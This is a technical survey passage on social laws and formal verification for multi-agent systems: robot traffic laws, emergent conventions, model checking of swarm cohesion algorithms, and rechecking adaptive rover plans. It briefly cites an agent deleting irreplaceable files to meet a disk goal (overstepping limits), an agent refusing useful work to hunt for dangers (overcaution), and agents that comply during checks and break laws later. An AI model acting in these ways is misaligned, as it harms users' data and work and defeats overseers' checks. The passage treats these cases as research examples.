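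Each extra prohibition makes the other agents more predictable, but also removes an action the planner might have needed. Finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law in polynomial time, but no known method finds one in polynomial time in every case. Such a method would also solve many other problems in polynomial time, as would one for recognising orphans in the Game of Life.

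The proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, as a series of states that an agent must get through. The puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of letters satisfies every clause in a list, such as "x or y or not-z". Each clause becomes a state, and each letter and negated letter becomes an action. To get past "x or y or not-z", the agent must take one of those three actions, and an action works only if the social law forbids its opposite. So letting the agent use x means forbidding not-x, which amounts to declaring x true. A law that gets the agent past every clause exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With 60 letters, there are about 10¹⁸ possible assignments.

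Shoham and Tennenholtz do not think this result is entirely negative, since the designer has to find the law only once, before the robots start. They also prove that the problem becomes tractable if few transitions lead out of each state (at most proportional to log N) and three further conditions hold:

- The number of focal states stays below a fixed limit.
- Between any two focal states there is a plan that passes through the same sequence of states every time.
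- That plan is short, with a length at most proportional to log N / log log N.

If the designer drops any of the three conditions, the problem is NP-complete again. The last condition is severe, because for an agent with a million states the formula gives only about five steps, multiplied by some constant. A more natural case is an agent whose state splits into a few independent parts, such as its location, orientation and arm position. If only a handful of possible laws affect each part, a computer can go through all the candidates in polynomial time.

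Since then, researchers have used automated planning programs for much of this work. Fernandez and colleagues describe some programs that verify social laws and others that search for a law by trying different sets of forbidden actions, using each failure to narrow the search. These programs mostly deal with settings where the outcome of each action is certain.

### Forbidding no more than necessary

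Several useful laws may exist for the same robots, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz offer two ways to choose between them. A law is *minimal* if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids. A law is *simple*, roughly, if making it treat more situations alike would stop it being useful.

They illustrate the difference with robots on a ring of stations. The obvious law is that everyone always moves clockwise. It is simple, because it requires the same action everywhere, and a robot with no sensors at all can follow it. But it forbids far more than it needs to. A minimal law for the same ring has two prohibitions:

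- A robot may not stay still if there is another robot on the station just behind it.
- A robot may not move anticlockwise unless the two stations behind it are both empty.

On a ring of 20 stations, a robot following the clockwise law needs 19 steps to reach the station just behind it. Under the minimal law it needs one step if the two stations behind it are empty, but it has to detect whether they are, so a faulty sensor can cause a collision. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that no law for the ring is both simple and minimal. The grid law that lets robots choose between up and left has both properties.

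Loosening a law can be as hard as finding one. Deciding whether a useful law would stay useful if a single prohibition were lifted is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Deciding whether any useful law permits the same actions in every state is also NP-hard. Unnecessary prohibitions can be removed efficiently when each agent's only goal is to carry out a plan already fixed for it.

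The freedom of minimal laws mainly helps with goals and circumstances that the designer did not foresee. It does not necessarily improve the guarantee, because a robot on a crowded ring may still have to go all the way round under the minimal law.

### Robots that disobey

Each of these guarantees applies only if every robot obeys the law. On the four-by-four loop, if one robot breaks down, another will run into it within 15 steps, because every robot has to pass through every square and none can see what is ahead. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledged this problem in 1995 and left it open.

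Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge point out in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* that agents can break a law for different reasons. Some agents may never learn the law because a message fails to arrive. Some may gain by breaking it, while others, such as computer viruses, behave destructively without benefiting. An agent that keeps learning may also comply during every check and break the law later.

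One option is to build the law into the world, so that forbidden moves are impossible. In the Game of Life, for example, a cell cannot disobey Conway's rules. In a simulated grid, the program that moves the robots can enforce the law by ignoring any unlawful request. This is harder with physical robots, because their motors can jam regardless of what the software permits. Building in the law also prevents useful violations, such as driving the wrong way down a street to get around an obstacle the designer did not expect.

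Designers can also give agents a reason to obey. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) considers agents that care about the worst outcome they might face, and calls a law stable if no agent can improve its worst outcome by breaking the law while the other agent obeys. Stability also requires that all permitted choices have equally good worst outcomes. Some encounters have no stable law, and finding one is intractable in general. Where agents lack a natural incentive to obey, a designer can add penalties, but Ågotnes and colleagues note that violations can be hard to detect and that penalties are hard to impose across a large open network. Penalties can also hide evidence that a rule is bad. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes punishing different kinds of disobedience differently, and recording some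 of it as a sign that the law needs reform.

Ågotnes and colleagues ask how much agents can disobey a law before it stops working. In their example, four agents take turns to claim or release equipment at a conference that has one printer, two scanners and three computers. Agent a needs the printer and a computer, b the printer and a scanner, c a scanner and a computer, and d only a scanner. The aim is for every agent to get everything it needs, again and again. The law requires any agent that holds everything it needs to release it all on its next turn.

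Both a and b must comply, because either could otherwise keep the only printer for ever. Their compliance is not enough, because c and d could each keep a scanner and leave none for b. The law achieves its aim if either c or d also complies, so it can tolerate one offender, provided that offender is c or d. A designer who knew this could concentrate on making a and b reliable. Deciding whether a particular group is sufficient is co-NP-complete in general, so this kind of assurance may take a lot of computation for large systems.

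### Conventions that agents develop themselves

Designers cannot write some rules in advance because they don't yet know what the rules will need to cover. In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) imagine factory robots that must choose between two attachments for assembling parts, both invented after the robots were built. Either attachment works, but if two robots choose differently, joining their parts requires a costly conversion.

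Shoham and Tennenholtz model this as a game that random pairs of agents play repeatedly. Each agent gains 1 point if the two choices match and loses 1 if they don't. An agent's only rule is to switch to the other option if that option has earned it more in total over a recent period than its current one. This rule is local, so no agent needs to know what the population as a whole is doing. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the probability of all agents settling on the same option approaches 1 as the game continues, and that once settled, they never change.

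The agreement is emergent, but the designer can prove in advance that it will almost certainly arise. The designer cannot predict which option the agents will agree on, and mismatches will continue until they agree. The designer must also still assume that every agent follows the rule for switching.

The theorem sets no practical time limit, so the researchers ran simulations with 100 agents. After 800 encounters, more than 85% of the agents agreed in 3,010 of 4,000 trials. When agents forgot their past results each time they switched choices, this rose to 3,298 trials, apparently because old results reflected choices that others had since abandoned. With a well-chosen memory length, the time to full agreement came close to the theoretical minimum, which grows in proportion to n log n for n agents.

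The same theorem covers a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by exploiting the other, although both do better if they cooperate than if they try to exploit each other. Agents that follow the rule will eventually all cooperate, but in the simulations this took so long that Shoham and Tennenholtz judged the rule useless for most practical purposes in this game.

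## Checking whether robot swarms stay together

Traffic laws work well for preventing collisions because the goal and the robots' moves can both be described in terms of squares and steps. Keeping a swarm together is harder to turn into rules, because it is a property of the whole group and each robot can only drive, turn and listen for its neighbours. The designer has to write local rules that seem likely to keep the group together, then check whether they do.

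### From a description of the whole to rules for the parts

Refinement turns an abstract specification into a program in small steps. At each step, engineers add detail and prove that the new version preserves the behaviour of the old one. In *Emergent Properties Do Not Refine*, Polack and Stepney (2005) tried to apply refinement to a very simple goal, a system in which gliders travel across a region and two that meet become one. They chose to build it as a cellular automaton, like the Game of Life.

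Refinement normally turns each abstract operation into a concrete one, but "move the glider" has no concrete counterpart because cells do not move. Over four steps, the box around Life's glider shifts one square in one direction, stays put, shifts one square at right angles to the first shift, and stays put again. The glider's diagonal movement exists only as the sum of these steps. Giving the cells a "move" instruction would defeat the purpose, since the movement is supposed to emerge.

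The starting state is another difficulty. An ordinary program can usually start empty, but an empty grid never produces a glider, and the designer can't work out which pattern to start with from the description of a glider or of a cell. Polack and Stepney expect that designers will always have to rig the starting state, probably by choosing from a catalogue of patterns already known to work. Myreen and Carneiro's later proof about mega-cells fits this, since they built their circuits from collisions known to leave no debris. But Polack and Stepney worked through only one example, so they give reasons to doubt refinement but don't prove that it must fail.

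NASA faced a much larger version of this problem when it studied a possible mission called ANTS (Autonomous Nano Technology Swarm), in which 1,000 spacecraft of about a kilogram each would explore the asteroid belt. About 80% would be workers with one instrument each. "Rulers" would choose which asteroids to study and assemble teams, and "messengers" would relay information. The craft might be out of contact with Earth for long periods, so engineers would struggle to notice or correct bad behaviour after launch. *Verification of NASA Emergent Systems*, by Rouff, Vanderbilt and colleagues, surveys formal methods (mathematical notations for describing and analysing systems) and tries four of them on part of the design.

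| Method | Strength | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating Sequential Processes | Finding errors that depend on the order in which messages arrive | No way to evaluate emergent behaviour |
| Weighted Synchronous Calculus of Communicating Systems | Predicting behaviour from priorities and probabilities | No memory for the mission's goals |
| X-Machines | A memory that can track changing goals | Little help with prediction |
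| Unity Logic | Reasoning about simple states | Too limited for abstract ideas such as goals |

Rouff and colleagues recommended combining several methods. Winfield, Sa and colleagues (2005), in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, interpreted the study as showing that none of the four methods was sufficient on its own. They instead proposed temporal logic, a notation built on "always" and "eventually", and tried it on a much simpler swarm.

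### The alpha algorithm and its law

That swarm runs the alpha algorithm, which Julien Nembrini studied in a 2005 thesis. It holds robots together using only short-range radio. No robot has any information about its own position or the position of the group. Each one repeatedly broadcasts a message and counts the robots within range, which are its neighbours. The designer picks a number, α, and every robot then follows the same rules:

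- Drive forward by default.
- If the number of neighbours falls below α, turn round.
- When the number recovers, turn in a random direction, so that the swarm does not collapse into a clump.

A higher α gives a smaller, more tightly connected swarm.

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, checked this algorithm against the law that every robot is connected infinitely often, where "connected" means having at least α neighbours. Under this law, a robot may become disconnected for a while, but it must always reconnect later.

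This is a liveness property, so no finite stretch of a run can refute it. If the model is finite, a model checker can still refute it by finding a run that returns to an earlier state without a certain robot having been connected in between. The swarm could repeat that loop forever, and that robot would never be connected again.

A swarm can obey this law without staying together. With α = 1, a swarm of four could split into two pairs that drive off in different directions, and every robot would still have a neighbour. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge this, but they checked only swarms of two and three, which cannot split that way. Winfield and colleagues had also written down a stronger law, that from some point on, every robot has at least k neighbours. It has the same weakness, since the swarm could split into groups of k + 1.

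Real robots move continuously, which gives infinitely many possible positions. Dixon and colleagues therefore placed them on a square grid whose edges wrap round, so that a robot leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. Each square holds at most one robot. A robot faces north, south, east or west, moves one square at a time, and detects others in the eight squares around it. It is always in one of two modes, "forward" or "coherence", and with α = 1 it behaves as follows:

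| Mode | With a neighbour | Without a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Move forward | Turn round and switch to coherence |
| Coherence | Turn left or right and switch to forward | Move forward |

A robot that turns also moves one square in its new direction. If another robot is in the way, it steps aside, or backwards if both sides are full.

### Four assumptions about timing

The model also has to specify when the robots move relative to each other. Dixon and colleagues tried four possibilities:

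- Fair asynchrony: the robots move in any order, and one can take any finite number of steps before another moves.
- Non-strict turn-taking: every robot moves once per round, but the order can change between rounds.
- Strict turn-taking: the robots move one at a time in a fixed order.
- Synchrony: all the robots move at once.

They checked two robots on grids from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8, and three robots on 5 by 5 and 6 by 6 grids. Grid size did not affect the results.

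| Timing | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fair asynchrony | Law fails | Law fails |
| Non-strict turn-taking | Law fails | Law fails |
| Strict turn-taking | Law fails | Law fails |
| Synchrony | Law holds | Law fails |

Dixon and colleagues concluded that synchrony was the best of the four models. They had started with fair asynchrony, which seemed natural because real robots share no clock, but it lets one robot take hundreds of steps while another stands still. In one failing run, two robots lost contact and drove for ever, one west and the other south. Turn-taking is less extreme, but a robot that loses its neighbour may still have to wait before it can react. Synchrony is closer to how the real robots behave. They move at nearly the same speed and check their connections several times during each step, so two that lose contact turn round at almost the same moment.

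Their reasoning is plausible, but they settled on synchrony after seeing the results, and it was the only assumption under which any case passed. The result for two robots therefore needs separate evidence that the hardware operates synchronously. For example, the result would not cover a robot whose radio reacts late.

Two robots that move in synchrony drive together forever if they face the same way. If they face different ways, they separate, turn round, meet again and turn at random, so neither is permanently lost.

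### The robot that never catches up

With a third robot, the swarm can separate permanently. In one failing run on the 5 by 5 grid, robots A and B start in the same column, both heading north. Robot C starts in the next column, beside A, heading south. The rows are numbered 0 to 4 from south to north, and row 4 is next to row 0 because the grid wraps round.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
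| 0 | Row 0, north | Row 1, north | Row 0, south |
| 1 | Row 1, north | Row 2, north | Row 4, south |
| 2 | Row 2, north | Row 3, north | Row 0, north |
| 3 | Row 3, north | Row 4, north | Row 1, north |
| 7 | Row 2, north | Row 3, north | Row 0, north |

C moves one row south, loses contact and turns round. When it gets back to row 0, A is two rows ahead, but C can detect only robots in the next row. All three now move north at the same speed, so C never catches up. A and B still have each other as neighbours, which is enough when α = 1, so neither turns back. At step 7 every robot has the same position, direction and mode as at step 2, so the run can repeat for ever.

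Dixon and colleagues prove that if a synchronous failing run would occur in the same way on an unlimited grid, it is also possible on every larger wrapped grid, so the small grid does not explain such failures. When they let robots detect others two squares away, two robots still passed and three still failed. Three robots also failed with α set to 2, which required each to have both of the others as neighbours, because all three could end up driving in the same direction, each too far from at least one of the others. With both changes, there was still a failing run on the 8 by 8 grid.

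They then put the settings and starting positions from the failing runs into a separate simulation, which did not confine the robots to a small grid. Each time, they were able to observe the same kind of failure. The model checker had therefore found a real weakness in the algorithm despite the simplifications. The weakness, which Nembrini had already identified, is that the other robots may not react when a robot loses its only link to the swarm.

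Checking was feasible only for tiny swarms because of state explosion, the exponential growth in the number of joint states as robots are added. On a 5 by 5 grid, a robot has 25 possible squares, 4 directions and 2 modes, which makes 200 states. Two robots have up to 200² = 40,000 joint states, three have up to 8 million, and ten have up to about 10²³. When the robots moved in synchrony, the checks took less than a second for two robots, but up to an hour for three on the 5 by 5 grid and longer on the 6 by 6. Typical experiments with the alpha algorithm use 40 robots and an α of 5, 10 or 15.

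Dixon and colleagues argue that two or three robots are a harder test than a large swarm, because a robot with few neighbours is more easily separated from the group. That may be true, but neither result for three robots shows what 40 would do.

### Every size at once

Nobody can check all swarm sizes one at a time, because there are infinitely many, and no general method can check them all together. The problem is undecidable for much the same reason as the halting problem, since an unlimited supply of robots can serve as the unlimited memory of a Turing machine. Researchers can still look for methods that work on some kinds of swarm.

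Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, keep exact track of only the robots that the law mentions. If the law is about each robot individually, tracking one is enough, because all the robots are identical. For the rest of the swarm, they record which states contain at least one robot, but not how many robots each contains. A snapshot of the swarm might include "one or more robots on square (2, 3), heading north in forward mode". There are only finitely many such snapshots, however large the swarm.

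This abstract model includes everything that a swarm of any size can do, and possibly some things that no real swarm can. So if the law holds in the abstract model, it holds for every size. If the law fails there, the program searches for a cutoff, a size c such that the law either holds at c and every larger size or fails at all of them. The search may never end, because some swarms have no cutoff.

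For the alpha algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid, the program found a cutoff of three in about nine minutes. The law fails for three robots, so it fails for every larger swarm too. In the failing run, two robots head east, while the third heads west, turns round and trails behind them forever. Adding robots does not help because all the extra ones might also head east. Without the cutoff, the program took 197 seconds to check five robots and ran out of time on seven.

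Kouvaros and Lomuscio give α as 2, but they report that the law holds for a swarm of exactly two, where no robot can have two neighbours. In the failing run, they describe the two leading robots as connected, although each has only the other as a neighbour. Both statements make sense if one neighbour is enough for a robot to count as connected, so the value of 2 may be a mistake or reflect a different way of counting.

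A more serious limitation is that the model leaves out collision avoidance. The result covers swarms of every size on a 5 by 5 grid. This makes sense only if any number of robots can share a square, which is impossible for real robots.

### Calculating a threshold

In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) restricted the robots' behaviour further so that their procedure always gives an answer. The robots are identical and all move at once on a finite arena that wraps round at the edges. A robot's next state can depend on which actions its neighbours perform, but not on how many neighbours perform each one.

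The last restriction matters most. Suppose an extra robot joins the swarm, starts in the same state as an existing robot and copies everything it does. No other robot can detect any difference. A larger swarm can therefore do everything that a smaller one can, and adding robots never removes a possible behaviour. Only finitely many behaviours differ in ways that matter to a given law, so once the swarm is large enough to show all of them, adding more robots cannot change the verdict. Kouvaros and Lomuscio calculate a sufficient size in three steps:

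1. Build the abstract model. They track the robots that the law mentions exactly, and record only which states the others occupy.
2. Prune it. They lay out the model's possible runs as a branching tree. Some branches go round loops for ever, so they cut each branch before it repeats any loop d + 1 times, where d is the number of levels of "always", "eventually" and similar terms nested inside one another in the law. A law with d levels cannot distinguish between runs that differ only in further repetitions. The tree that remains is finite.
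3. Count the robots. For each branch, they work out how many robots it would take to act it out. Suppose one kind of move leads into a state, but at the next step robots leave it by three different kinds of move. The arrivals guarantee only one robot and three are necessary, so the count goes up by two. They add up these extra robots along each branch, take the largest total, and add the number of robots that the law mentions.

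The law either holds for every swarm of this size or larger, or fails for all of them. One ordinary model-checking run at this size determines which. If the law holds, Kouvaros and Lomuscio call it an emergent behaviour and the size an emergence threshold. The procedure may not find the smallest threshold.

Their example is the beta algorithm, which Nembrini designed to fix the flaw in alpha. When a robot loses a neighbour, it checks how many of its remaining neighbours can still detect the lost robot, and turns round if too few can. In the failing run above, A would check whether B could still detect C, and would go back if not. If a robot gains neighbours and has no reason to go back, it turns left or right at random. Otherwise it drives forward.

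The law is much stricter than the one for alpha. It requires every robot to know that it will eventually be connected to every other robot, directly or through a chain of neighbours, and will stay connected for ever. In the technical sense used here, a robot knows something if it is true in every situation the robot cannot distinguish from its actual one. For a 5 by 5 arena and a range of one square, Kouvaros and Lomuscio calculated a threshold of 16. They conclude that the law fails for every swarm of 16 or more robots, so the robots do not reliably gather into a stable group.

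The evidence for this failure is weaker than the evidence about alpha. Kouvaros and Lomuscio write that a model checker "would return false" for 16 robots, but they do not report running one and had not yet implemented the procedure. Sixteen robots with 200 states each would have up to about 7 × 10³⁶ joint states, and the beta algorithm needs more than 200 states per robot. A checker might still find a failing run quickly, without searching every joint state.

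Kouvaros and Lomuscio describe a robot as turning back when the count is less than a number β, which they set to 0. No count is less than zero, so a robot following that rule would never turn back. They may have meant "at most β", but if their model follows the wording, its failure is weak evidence against the beta algorithm as Nembrini designed it.

The copying argument also limits what this kind of model can represent. Suppose a law must hold on every run, and it fails for some swarm that contains at least one robot besides those the law mentions. It then fails for every larger swarm too, because the extra robots might all copy one of the others. Adding robots can make new behaviour possible, such as a run in which the swarm reaches every corner of the arena, but it can't make the law hold. The beta law concerns pairs of robots, so a failing run with three robots would have shown that it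 fails for all larger swarms, without any threshold.

### Whether a proved behaviour is still emergent

Kouvaros and Lomuscio apply the word "emergent" to behaviour proved in advance, which is a contradiction under some definitions. Bedau's weak emergence covers only properties that nobody can derive without simulation, so a proof that doesn't rely on simulation shows that the property was never weakly emergent. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère's test requires the observer to be surprised, and someone who has read the proof will not be.

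On the opposing view, emergence depends on how the behaviour arises, not on what people know about it. Polack and Stepney rely on the difference between the language used to describe the whole and the language used to describe the parts. A proof does not remove that difference, since the alpha rules still contain no instruction about the shape or unity of the swarm. Winfield and colleagues also see no contradiction between proof and emergence. They want to prove that desired behaviours are guaranteed to emerge, because a swarm that only might behave as intended would be unsuitable for most practical applications.

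Even on Bedau's definition, whether a result counts as weakly emergent depends on how it is proved. A model checker that works through the states of three robots comes close to simulating every possible run, so its result may still count as weakly emergent. The copying argument is a short cut because it extends that result to infinitely many larger swarms without examining any of them.

The second view seems more useful for engineering, because it lets designers aim for both emergence and a proof. But Kouvaros and Lomuscio's threshold definition is too broad to settle what emergence is. For example, one law says that every robot always faces north, south, east or west. It holds for swarms of every size, so it has a threshold and counts as emergent, even though it is built into each robot. Dixon and colleagues use "truly emergent" more narrowly, to describe a swarm moving as a group towards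 a light, which typically takes at least five robots.

### Random choices

Extra robots can always copy each other in principle, but if they choose their moves at random, a large group is very unlikely to keep making the same choices. A swarm can therefore become more reliable as it grows. In *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2018) calculate thresholds for laws that must hold with a certain probability before a deadline.

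They tested the method on simulated ants that have to visit every cell of a grid. Each cell stores a number. An ant adds one to the number on its own cell, reads the numbers on the four cells next to it, and moves to the lowest, choosing at random if there is a tie. All the ants start in one corner, and the grid wraps round. The law is that, with at least a given probability, the ants visit every cell before the deadline. The table shows how many ants are sufficient:

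| Required probability | 3 by 3 grid, 7 time steps | 5 by 5 grid, 13 time steps |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 | 70 |
| 50% | 20 | 85 |
| 75% | 26 | 105 |
| 95% | 38 | 145 |
| 99% | 51 | 183 |

Fifty-one ants seem a lot for nine cells. One reason for the high number is that the deadline, step seven, is the earliest any ant could mark the farthest cell on the small grid. That cell is two moves away, each move takes three time steps, and marking takes one more. The method also sets the number high enough that, with high probability, every possible route has at least one ant, although fewer routes would often be enough to cover the grid. The smallest sufficient number may therefore be much lower.

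These calculations quickly become too large. On a 10 by 10 grid, the program took about four seconds to show that a threshold exists for a probability of 25%, but it ran out of time before finding one.

The deadline guarantees that the check will give an answer. A later paper, *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2022), allows laws about runs of unlimited length, such as a law that robots carrying an object will probably get it to its destination eventually. Checking such laws for every swarm size is undecidable in general, so the paper's procedure sometimes gives no answer. Lomuscio and Pirovano applied it to examples that included robots searching for food and robots moving along a track.

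### Faulty robots

All the results so far assume that every robot follows its rules. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2018), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, asked what share of the robots can be faulty before a law fails for the others. They gave some robots running the alpha algorithm a fault that could stop them from turning when they should. Using the program, they found that the law first fails when 33% of the robots are faulty.

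To keep the calculation manageable, Kouvaros and colleagues accepted an error of up to 25 percentage points in the result for swarms of any size. Their theorem therefore guarantees the law for all sizes only if the share of faulty robots is below 33% minus 25%, or about 8%. In another example, robots carry an object together, and faulty ones choose the wrong direction. The program gave a figure of 50%, but the permitted error was also 50 percentage points, so the theorem gives no guarantee that covers all swarm sizes. A finer calculation would narrow these margins but require checking larger swarms.

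The alpha algorithm tolerates some faults in the fault study, but the earlier check found that it fails even without them, apparently because the robots started differently. In the fault study, the robots begin by facing every possible direction between them. In the earlier failing run, two robots begin heading east and one heading west. A designer who relied on the fault study would have to make sure that the robots in a real swarm also start out facing every direction between them.

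### Research in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work is still at the stage of writing specifications. *Towards a Formal Specification for Self-organized Shape Formation in Swarm Robotics* (2025) specifies the states and events of robots that arrange themselves into a shape, and of the shape itself. It leaves other tasks, such as navigation and searching for food, to future work.

Tests on realistic swarms are also rare. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) surveys 330 papers that proposed new methods for controlling swarms, verifying them or managing their tasks. Only 8% included outdoor experiments, and only 1% included any with more than three drones. Many of the newer verification methods have run only in simulation, or indoors with a local wireless network and cameras that track each robot's position very precisely. Most of the proofs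 about grids leave out the less accurate positions and less reliable communication that drones have outdoors.

The same project moves part of the checking from before the flight to during it. As they fly, the drones check for possible collisions using reachability analysis, which works out where each drone could get to within a short time. This lets them fly closer together than they could under methods that keep them as far apart as possible. The checks and the messages between drones take time, so a designer has to balance the size of the swarm against how far ahead and how often the drones check. The law is also more modest than the one for the alpha algorithm, because it forbids collisions but does not require the swarm to stay together.

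## Rechecking rovers whose plans evolve

The swarm robots keep the same rules while they run, so a check beforehand can cover everything they do. An agent that learns changes its rules as it runs, so a proof about the old rules may not hold for the new ones. Guaranteeing its behaviour requires either limiting what it can learn or checking it again after each change.

### Turning Asimov's First Law into something testable

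In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) argued that before people release autonomous agents into the world, they need a credible and computationally tractable way to make the agents obey Asimov's First Law. That law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up.

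Weld and Etzioni proposed two narrower kinds of constraint in place of the undefined "harm". A *dont-disturb* constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false, such as "every file either still exists or is on a backup tape". A *restore* constraint names a condition that the agent may make false but must make true again before it finishes, for example by recompressing any file it uncompressed. The agent must refuse an order that it can't carry out without breaking a *dont-disturb* constraint, but an order overrides a *restore* constraint.

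Their agent plans a sequence of actions before it acts. Each time it considers adding an action, it checks the action's effects against every *dont-disturb* constraint. Deleting a document would break the backup constraint unless a copy is on tape, so the agent must copy the document first or find another way to free space. The check is quick because the time it takes grows only in proportion to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

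*Dont-disturb* constraints forbid only new damage. If a private file is already readable by everyone, an agent that must keep private files unreadable does not have to fix it. This makes the law weaker, but no set of these constraints can contradict itself, since an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all.

Weld and Etzioni made less progress on harm through inaction. They worried that an agent with a duty to prevent harm might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. Their method also assumes that the agent knows the complete state of the world, that its actions have predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world, an assumption that fails once there is a second agent.

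Diana Gordon took up the call for groups of agents that learn in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000). Gordon gives "Never delete a user's file" as an example of a testable version of the First Law. An agent is "Asimovian" if it can check reasonably quickly whether such laws still hold after it has adapted.

### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon illustrates the method with three agents on another planet. A far rover collects samples and data and delivers them to an intermediary rover. The intermediary delivers them to a lander, which transmits data to Earth.

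Each agent's plan is a finite-state automaton, which is a fixed set of states with arrows between them. The agent's state determines which actions it may take. At every time step, all three agents choose an action, observe what the others did, and follow the arrow whose condition matches. The lander's plan looks like this:

| Lander's state | Permitted actions | Next state if the intermediary receives | Next state if the intermediary delivers |
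|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitting | Transmit or pause | Receiving after a transmission, pausing after a pause | Transmitting |
| Receiving | Receive | Transmitting | Receiving |
| Pausing | Pause | Receiving | Transmitting |

The agents must obey two laws:

- The no-clash law: the intermediary never delivers while the lander is transmitting. In temporal logic this is □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit), where □ means "always".
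- The delivery law: whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives. This is □(F-deliver → ◇L-receive), where ◇ means "eventually".

The no-clash law is a safety property of a type that Gordon calls Invariance. The delivery law is a liveness property of a type called Response, in which one action (the trigger) requires another to follow.

Both laws concern what several agents do, so a model checker has to combine their plans into a product automaton. This automaton has one joint state for every combination of individual states, here 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, and an arrow between two joint states only if the conditions on all the individual arrows can hold at the same time. Gordon's model checker found that both laws hold, which would be hard to see by looking at the three plans separately.

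The agents then go through the following cycle:

1. A designer writes the initial plans, or an evolutionary algorithm produces them by repeatedly mutating random plans and keeping the most successful.
2. A model checker checks the product, and someone repairs the plans if a law fails.
3. The agents start work.
4. When conditions change, an agent makes a small mutation to its plan.
5. The agent with the most computing power updates the product and checks the laws again.
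6. If a law fails, the agent tries a different mutation or repairs the plan. The cycle then continues from step 4.

### A small change to the lander's plan

Gordon shows that a mutation can make a new joint state reachable. In the example, the mutation deletes the lander's transition from "transmitting" to "receiving", so the lander stays in its transmitting state in the situation where it used to switch.

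At the start, the far rover is collecting, the intermediary is receiving and the lander is transmitting. The far rover chooses to deliver, the intermediary receives, and the lander transmits. The three agents then move to these states:

| Agent | Under the old plan | Under the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Far rover | Delivering | Delivering |
| Intermediary | Delivering | Delivering |
| Lander | Receiving | Transmitting |

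Under the new plan, the intermediary may only deliver, while the lander may transmit or pause. If the lander transmits, the agents break the no-clash law at the second step. They can also get stuck, because the intermediary keeps delivering as long as the lander transmits, and the lander stays in its transmitting state as long as the intermediary delivers. The lander then never receives anything, so the delivery law fails as well.

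The lander's plan looks safe on its own, since the lander may take exactly the same actions in each state as before. The fault appears only when that plan is combined with the intermediary's, which relied on the lander being ready to receive.

Deleting an action would have been safe. If the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete "transmit" from its permitted actions, and both laws will still hold. Gordon proved this for all such deletions, so nobody needs to run the model checker again.

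### Changes that preserve a law

Gordon considers two arrangements. The agents may all follow copies of one joint plan, in which case learning changes the joint plan directly. Or each agent may have a separate plan, as in the lander example, and change only that. The proofs give these results:

| Change | One joint plan | Separate plans |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an arrow, narrow its condition, or remove an action | Preserves every law | Preserves every law |
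| Move a condition to an existing arrow from the same state, or to a loop that keeps the agent where it is | Preserves Invariance laws but not always Response laws | May break either |
| Move a condition to a new arrow that leads to a different state | May break either | May break either |
| Add an arrow, widen its condition, or add an action | May break either | May break either |

Removing part of a plan can only reduce the set of possible runs, so if every run obeyed the law before, every remaining run still does. This holds for Response laws too, even when the removed arrow lies between a trigger and its response.

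But the proof covers only runs that continue for ever, so a plan that got stuck before the response would not count as breaking the law. Gordon assumes that the learner always leaves each agent with a next state, whatever the others do. The learner should also check that the changed plan still permits some runs, since a plan that permits none obeys every law. Gordon was still developing an efficient way to make this check.

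Moving a condition within a joint plan to an existing arrow or a loop makes no new action reachable, so a forbidden action stays out of reach. But the move can change how often actions repeat, which matters for Response laws. In Gordon's counterexample, the law is that action *d* must eventually follow action *a*. The agent takes action *b* to get to state 2. There, *e* keeps it in state 2, and *a* takes it to state 3, after which *d* always follows eventually. A mutation deletes the arrow to state 3 and makes *a* another action that keeps the agent in state 2. The agent can now take *b* and then repeat *a* for ever without taking *d*. If *a* means picking up a sample and *d* means delivering one, the agent could keep picking up samples without delivering any.

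When agents have separate plans, even the guarantee for Invariance laws no longer holds. A joint arrow exists only where the agents' individual conditions overlap, so widening one agent's condition can create a new one. The lander's mutation only moved a condition to a loop in its own plan, but it opened a path in the product to a joint state that had been unreachable.

The changes that are safe for every law only remove behaviour. An agent restricted to them could cope with a broken transmitter by not transmitting, but could never learn to do anything its original plan did not allow. To gain new behaviour, it generally has to make changes that need checking.

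### Rechecking only what changed

A full recheck rebuilds the product and searches it from the beginning. Gordon's incremental methods save time by assuming the law held before the change, so they look only for new breaches.

One of these methods works after a change to any single entry in an agent's transition table. It updates only the joint states that include the changed state. It then searches from those joint states that the earlier check had reached, following the changed action first and then everything that can happen afterwards. In the worst case this is still the whole product, so the method might save almost no work.

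There are much faster tests for a joint plan when the only change is to widen the condition on an existing arrow. For an Invariance law, the test simply checks whether the newly permitted action is forbidden. For a Response law, it looks at the actions that already allow the agent to follow the arrow:

- If they supply the required response, some run may depend on it. The new action must therefore supply the response too, and must not be a trigger.
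- Otherwise, the new action only has to avoid being a trigger.

If a change passes this test, the law still holds. But the test also rejects some harmless changes, because it does not check whether the response would come later anyway.

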